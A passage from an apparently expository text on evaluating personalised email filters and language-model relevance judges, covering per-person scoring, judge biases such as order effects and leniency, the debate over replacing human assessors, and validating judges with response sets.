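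The second requirement is a separate score for each person. If a developer pools everyone's messages, people with more mail count for more, and a filter can score well without being able to sort anyone's inbox. Suppose two colleagues receive the same number of messages, and one marks 60 percent of hers as important while the other marks 5 percent of his. A filter that shows all of her messages and none of his would be right 77.5 percent of the time, even though it doesn't separate important messages from unimportant ones within either inbox. Scoring the filter's ranking of each person's messages separately, then averaging over people, reveals this failure.

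The test set should also include people who are not in the training data, along with new messages from people who are. These are different tasks, and Alrashed and colleagues' predictions were less accurate for Outlook users outside the training data. A company that sells a filter to new customers needs to know how well it works for them, ideally with separate results for customers who have given no labels, ten labels and fifty labels. For existing users, the test messages should be later than the training messages, since priorities change.

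Developers should report results for the people the system serves worst, but the lowest score in a group is partly bad luck. If a filter had a 75 percent chance of finding each important message for every one of 100 people, and each person had 20 such messages, the lowest score would usually be about 50 percent. A developer can use one set of messages to find the people with the lowest scores and another set to measure how badly the filter serves them. If their scores rise on the second set, the low scores were probably due to chance. If the group includes payroll clerks and they all stay near 30 percent, the filter has a problem finding important payroll messages.

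Models that predict how opinion will split, instead of what one person wants, need a different test. Khurana and colleagues propose seven requirements for models of subjective judgement, including that predicted shares match the real spread of opinion and that minority views appear in the output. A model could meet these requirements and still not predict what each person wants. For example, a well-calibrated model could correctly predict that 40 percent of the office will care about a car-park notice without identifying who should see it.

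### Why shared test sets are worth keeping

Tests like these are expensive and hard to repeat because each participant has to label their own mail and few will let anyone publish it. If another team gets a better score with other participants, it can't tell whether its filter is better or the inboxes were easier. A shared test set gives every team the same items and labels, so a difference in score must come from the systems. Voorhees (2002) argues in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that this control makes experiments more powerful and cheaper than studies of users. In her slides, she adds that laboratory tests are better at showing why a system fails, and that many techniques developed on shared collections later improved search in real use.

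That record is strong evidence when people's needs largely coincide. Anyone who searches their mail for "office lease" wants a system that can find messages about the lease, whatever they plan to do with them. Different assessors can determine which of two systems does this better if there are many queries and the systems aren't nearly tied.

A company choosing an email filter could therefore use both kinds of test. A shared set would take little work to run and would rule out filters that can't recognise a deadline or find a message on a given topic. The company could then try the remaining two or three on the inboxes of volunteers from every department, including payroll, and compare the results person by person.

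## Language models as relevance raters

Shared test sets and tests on volunteers' inboxes both need people to label items, which is slow and expensive. Many developers now use an LLM judge, a large language model that replaces a human rater, for some of this work. LLM judges often rank search systems in much the same order as people do, but their individual labels differ from people's in systematic ways. They also have the same difficulty as a human stranger in judging what matters to someone else.

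### How a model assigns a label

The developer writes a prompt that contains the guideline, the query and a document, and asks the model for a grade, for example from 0 to 3. The developer can often also read the probability that the model gave to each possible grade, and use it as a measure of confidence. Alternatively, the developer can show the model two documents and ask which is more relevant.

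Language models are attractive as relevance raters mainly because they can produce labels at scale. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) collected 1.7 million relevance labels from models for *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, far more than a panel of assessors could supply. Using models also avoids errors caused by human raters tiring or forgetting the guideline halfway through a batch.

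A language model's relevance judgments can depend on the order in which it sees the passages. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small models which of two passages was more relevant, then asked again with the passages in the opposite order. The models reversed their choice for 24 to 45 percent of pairs. When they chose the same passage both times, their choice matched the human grades 85 to 93 percent of the time. Larger models may be more consistent, but swapping the order is a simple way to check any judge that compares documents.

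### Whose importance Argo records

Ray and colleagues built Argo to label the importance of company email at low cost. They took 8,000 messages from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 label them. Each message got a priority from 1 to 5 and four yes-or-no labels for whether it was urgent and whether it needed a reply, a meeting, or some other action.

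The Argo paper estimates that labelling email with GPT-4.1 at current volumes would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars a month. Argo therefore uses a small model to judge priority first, and a larger one only if the small model's confidence is too low. A simple classifier handles the yes-or-no labels. This costs 148 to 167 times less than GPT-4.1, with almost no loss of quality.

But "quality" here means agreement with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 misjudged what mattered to a manager, a system that got it right would score lower. None of the labels came from the people who received the messages, so they record GPT-4.1's estimate of a message's importance rather than how much it mattered to its recipient. GPT-4.1 was in much the same position as the two outsiders who labelled Lucca's inbox. Ray and colleagues leave users' feedback and job roles to future work.

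The labels may also reflect the model's own criteria for importance. Fewer than 4 percent of high-priority messages were not urgent. Ray and colleagues treat such overlaps as a property of email that can save money, because the system can skip questions whose answers it can predict. However, GPT-4.1 supplied both labels, so the overlap could equally arise because the model barely distinguishes importance from urgency. Such a model would give too low a priority to important messages that can wait, such as a job offer that is open for a month.

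Even a more capable model would have to give colleagues A and B the same label for every message, including the 20 on which they differ, if it received only the text. To do better, it would need information about the recipient, such as that person's past labels. The text may be enough when the labels follow a shared rule, such as the company's two criteria for urgent mail.

### Similar rankings from different labels

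The best evidence for LLM judges comes from comparing how search systems rank under human labels and under a model's labels. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) reports that studies making this comparison found a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more between the two rankings. At 0.8, the rankings disagree on the order of one pair of systems in ten. When Voorhees replaced one set of human assessors with another, the rankings disagreed on about 3 percent of pairs.

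Yu and colleagues describe two more results in favour of LLM judges. Thomas and colleagues chose their model and prompt by how well the labels matched feedback from real searchers, and the resulting judge was about as good as human assessors at identifying strong systems and difficult queries. Agreement with searchers is more persuasive than agreement with third-party labels, because the searchers knew what they wanted. Upadhyay and colleagues found that model labels could replace human ones for ranking the entries in a 2024 TREC evaluation, and that involving people in the labelling added little.

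The agreement is weaker among the best systems, where developers most need it. Saha and colleagues cite experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the top 20 systems, so the two rankings disagreed on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since the best systems have similar scores and a new human panel would also reorder some of them. A fair test would have a second human panel and a model relabel the documents, then compare how much each changes the order of the top 20.

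Keller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fröbe and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Large language model relevance assessors agree with one another more than with human assessors*. A team that checks one model against another could therefore see high agreement and mistake it for accuracy. Such agreement is at best evidence of reliability, and it may come from similar training.

### Inflated scores

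Yu and colleagues had the same four small models grade passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. The models gave 45 to 67 percent of passages a higher grade than the human assessor had, and 5 to 12 percent a lower one. They rarely gave the top grade to passages the assessor had rejected, but often gave them a middle grade.

These figures overstate the bias somewhat. The assessors had given more than half of the passages a 0, and no model can grade those too low, so even random mistakes would mostly raise the grades. The original assessors may also have been unusually strict. When Parry and colleagues had academics relabel part of the 2019 collection, the academics, like the models, gave the top grade more often than the original assessors had. But the larger models in Keller and colleagues' study were also lenient. Judging from the query alone, they labelled 71 percent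 of the 2019 passages and 63 percent of the 2020 passages relevant, compared with 44 and 32 percent in the human labels.

Saha and colleagues found that some language models called too many Wikipedia articles relevant, while larger, newer ones called too few. A developer therefore can't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to measure each model's threshold for relevance separately.

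Superficial features of a text also affect the grade a model gives it. In Yu and colleagues' tests, summarising a passage tended to lower its grade, even though a check had found that the meaning was the same. They also cite work by Alaofi and colleagues in which models overrated irrelevant passages that contained words from the query. Spammers could exploit that weakness, and a search system tuned on a model's labels could learn to favour such passages.

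The models' confidence scores are little help in spotting such mistakes. One of the four models had an average confidence of 0.987 on the 2019 passages it correctly called relevant and 0.989 on those it wrongly called relevant.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether models based their relevance judgments on the right text. They used a Wikipedia collection in which human assessors had highlighted the relevant parts of each article, and asked models to pick out the relevant text too. The models had particular trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant, or when the relevant text was scattered. This matters for email because the only important sentence may be a request for a signature at the end of a long thread.

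### A fuller description of the need

LLM judges often get only the query, while TREC's assessors traditionally also work from a written description of the searcher's need. Keller and colleagues tested whether models could write the missing descriptions and judge better with them. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the TREC assessors' grades and those of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table's third collection, Robust04, has descriptions written by people.

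| What the model received | 2019 | 2020 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC's own material | 0.41 (query only) | 0.39 (query only) | 0.56 (with human description) |
| A description that a model wrote from the query | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| The best description that a model wrote from the query and sample documents | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Descriptions written from the query alone didn't bring this model's labels closer to the human ones on the 2019 collection, and made almost no difference on the 2020 one. Agreement clearly improved when the model writing the description also saw relevant and non-relevant documents. One of each was enough to help in most cases. These examples carry information about what the assessors accepted, which the query lacks. On Robust04, no model-written description brought gpt-oss-120b's labels as close to the assessors' as the human-written one did.

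Full descriptions also made four models agree more with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on the 2019 collection and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the 2020 one. The share of passages they labeled relevant fell to 60 and 51 percent respectively, closer to the human figures but still well above them.

Keller and colleagues conclude that developers should always give LLM judges a full description, written by a model if no human has written one. This is reasonable advice for making labels more consistent, but a description invented from the query may only make every model judge relevance for the same imagined searcher. The academics who relabelled the query about dysarthria pictured two different people, and a model has no better way to tell which of them typed it. A description used to judge personal importance has to come from the person concerned.

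### The dispute over replacing assessors

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at NIST, opposes the practice in principle. His central objection is that a system better than the judge can't be identified by a test that uses the judge's labels. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 documents correctly, and its labels are used as the gold labels. A search system that repeats them scores 100 percent, while one that is right about every document scores 90 percent.

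Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz replied to Upadhyay and colleagues in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They designed a system to exploit the automatic judge and entered it in the TREC evaluation, where it achieved an artificially high score. A ranking that holds for systems built without the judge in mind may therefore fail once developers optimise for the judge. Search systems increasingly use language models to order their results, so a system and its judge may make the same mistakes even if nobody tries to exploit the judge.

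Human gold labels have the same defect, since a system also loses marks when it disagrees with a mistaken assessor. The academics' own ranking scored only 0.81 against the original TREC labels. The objection is stronger against LLM judges because one model labels every query, so its quirks can't cancel out as those of TREC's many assessors partly do.

Some researchers take a middle position and divide the work between models and people. Saha and colleagues describe a method by Takehi and colleagues that uses a few human grades to estimate how far to trust a model's score on each document, then sends the documents with doubtful scores to people. The human grades are essential because a model's raw confidence can be just as high when it is wrong. Saha and colleagues conclude that models can greatly reduce the human work but can't replace the assessors. The evidence supports this for tests that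 have to tell the best systems apart, though a model's labels are probably good enough for a rough first comparison of very different systems.

### Strangers judging for strangers

An assistant that remembers its users has to decide which of their traits matter to a new request. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared people and models on this decision. They used a model to extract traits, such as "user is a Java developer", from real people's conversations with a chatbot, then paired the traits with 41 new prompts. For each of 3,969 pairs, three people and five models judged whether the trait was relevant to the prompt.

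| | Result |
|---|---|
| Traits that each person marked as relevant | About 20% |
| Traits that each model marked as relevant | 40–60% |
| Average kappa between two people | 0.426 |
| Average kappa between two models | 0.597 |
| Average kappa between a model and a person | 0.300 |

Much of the gap between models and people could come from models having a lower threshold for marking a trait as relevant. If a person marks 20 percent of traits and a model marks 50 percent, kappa can't exceed 0.40 even if the model marks every trait the person did. The models marked between 82 and 98 percent of the traits that a majority of the people had marked, but more than 60 percent of the models' choices were traits the majority had not marked. To separate the threshold from a real difference in judgement, researchers could ask the models for graded scores, count only the top 20 percent as relevant, and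 calculate kappa again.

The instructions may also have contributed, because they defined a trait as relevant if it would affect the response in any way. One untrained model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question because the answer could draw a link to creative work. This is a defensible reading of the rule but poor judgement about what the user needs. The human raters seem to have applied a stricter, unwritten rule.

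Training on the human labels helped a good deal. It raised a small model's precision against the majority's labels from 27 to 61 percent, though recall fell from 94 to 67 percent. The model's overall accuracy after training was 87 percent. Always answering "not relevant" would have been right about 82 percent of the time, because the majority marked about 18 percent of traits as relevant.

These three third-party raters judged for users they had never met, and Zhang and colleagues had selected them partly for agreement. After a pilot with seven people, the researchers dropped two whose answers looked unlike the rest, then invited three whose kappas with one another were between 0.4 and 0.6. The study therefore shows that models differ from a small group of like-minded strangers. It can't show whether the models or the raters were closer to the users' own views, since nobody asked the users.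 A user might have welcomed an answer that drew on her work as a Java developer when all three raters saw no use for it, or might have found even the raters' choices intrusive.

The same three people also compared personalised answers with generic ones, and rated 54.6 percent of the personalised answers as no better. Every model judge gave higher ratings than the people did. Several models gave extra credit to answers that mentioned a trait outright, for instance by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions hardly affected the people's ratings. Across the five models, those that wrote more of these phrases also tended to reward them more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Five models is a small sample, but automatic tests become circular when the judge favours the same things the system tends to write. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally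 judge the answers.

### Forced choice and response sets

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by collecting several human labels per item, merging them into a gold label and counting how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this method can favour the wrong judge when more than one label is reasonable. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains the reasoning in detail.

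A rating form can make raters pick one option (forced choice) or let them select every option they consider reasonable (their response set). A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. Forced choice hides the third, because a rater who accepts both answers still has to pick one.

Suppose the query is "office lease" and the landlord has sent a message that painters will be in the lobby. The table shows how people and two LLM judges respond. For the judges, each percentage is the share of repeated runs of the same prompt that gave that response.

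| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "relevant" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Only "not relevant" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Both are reasonable | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Choose "relevant" if both are reasonable | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | – |
| **Choose "relevant" under forced choice** | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| **Include "relevant" in the response set** | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Judge 1 rates the same labels as reasonable for this message as people do, in the same proportions, but when both labels are reasonable, it picks the opposite one from people. Judge 2 never rates both labels as reasonable. Under forced choice, Judge 2 matches people perfectly, while Judge 1 has a different majority label. Suppose the company wants to show every message that at least half of its staff could reasonably call relevant. It would show this one based on ratings from people or Judge 1, but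 hide it based on Judge 2's ratings. Validating the judges by forced choice would therefore select Judge 2, even though it leads to the wrong decision.

Guerdan and colleagues write the distortion as

*O* = *F*(*E*θ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set when they read carefully, *E* adds their slips, *F* describes how they pick one option from a set, and *O* is the forced-choice result. Many different values of θ lead to the same *O*, so collecting more forced choices can't recover θ. For a yes-or-no question without slips, the missing information comes down to one number, β, the probability that someone who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes":

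share who accept "yes" = share who chose "yes" + β × (share who chose "no")

In the example, β is 0.5 for people, 0.25 for Judge 1 and 0 for Judge 2. For people, 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 gives the 70 percent in the table. Real models also differ in β, with estimates in the earlier version ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 for whether a summary was fluent.

The final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the standard methods performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. The performance measures were practical, such as how often a judge would agree with people on whether to allow or block an item, and how far it misjudged the share of items with some property.

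That figure has two limitations. The existing data contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume values of β for them, using the range they had estimated for models. The experiments therefore show how badly selection can go wrong if people resemble models in this respect, but they don't show how often this happens. The practical measures also counted an item as positive when enough raters had it in their response sets, which gives an advantage to a selection method based on response sets.

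The right standard depends on the use. For blocking harmful text, it makes sense to ask how many people could reasonably object. Deciding whether to open a message is a forced choice, so a forced choice by the recipient may be closer to what an email filter has to predict.

Response sets also don't distinguish doubt from differences between people. If 70 percent of staff accept "important" for the car-park notice, they may all be unsure, or most of them may drive. A stranger might select both answers because she doesn't know how the recipient gets to work, while the recipient would select only one.

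### Checking a judge without gold labels

A team should first decide whose judgement the model is meant to reproduce, then collect labels from those people. For a personal filter, the team should compare the model's ratings with each recipient's labels separately.

The team can then remove avoidable doubt from the question. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option that raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, people and the judge should select every reasonable answer, and the team should compare the shares who accept each option. A project that already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced-choice and select-all answers on a small sample to estimate β. In the earlier version's experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, comparing label distributions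 is usually better than comparing majority labels.

Agreement between the model judge and people should be compared with human agreement on the same items. A kappa of 0.40 between the judge and a recipient would be poor if the recipient's own repeat labels agreed at 0.81, but respectable if they agreed at only 0.45. The team should also report how many items the judge and the people each mark as relevant, because a different threshold alone can lower kappa and is easier to fix than a different idea of relevance. The team should test whether the judge can be misled by changing the order of documents, shortening them or adding query words to irrelevant ones.

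The last comparison should test whether the judge's labels lead to the same decision as human labels. If the team will use the judge to choose between two email filters, it can have recipients label a few hundred messages and check whether the same filter scores higher with both sets of labels. The team should keep those messages away from anyone who tunes the filters or the judge, and collect new ones when either changes.
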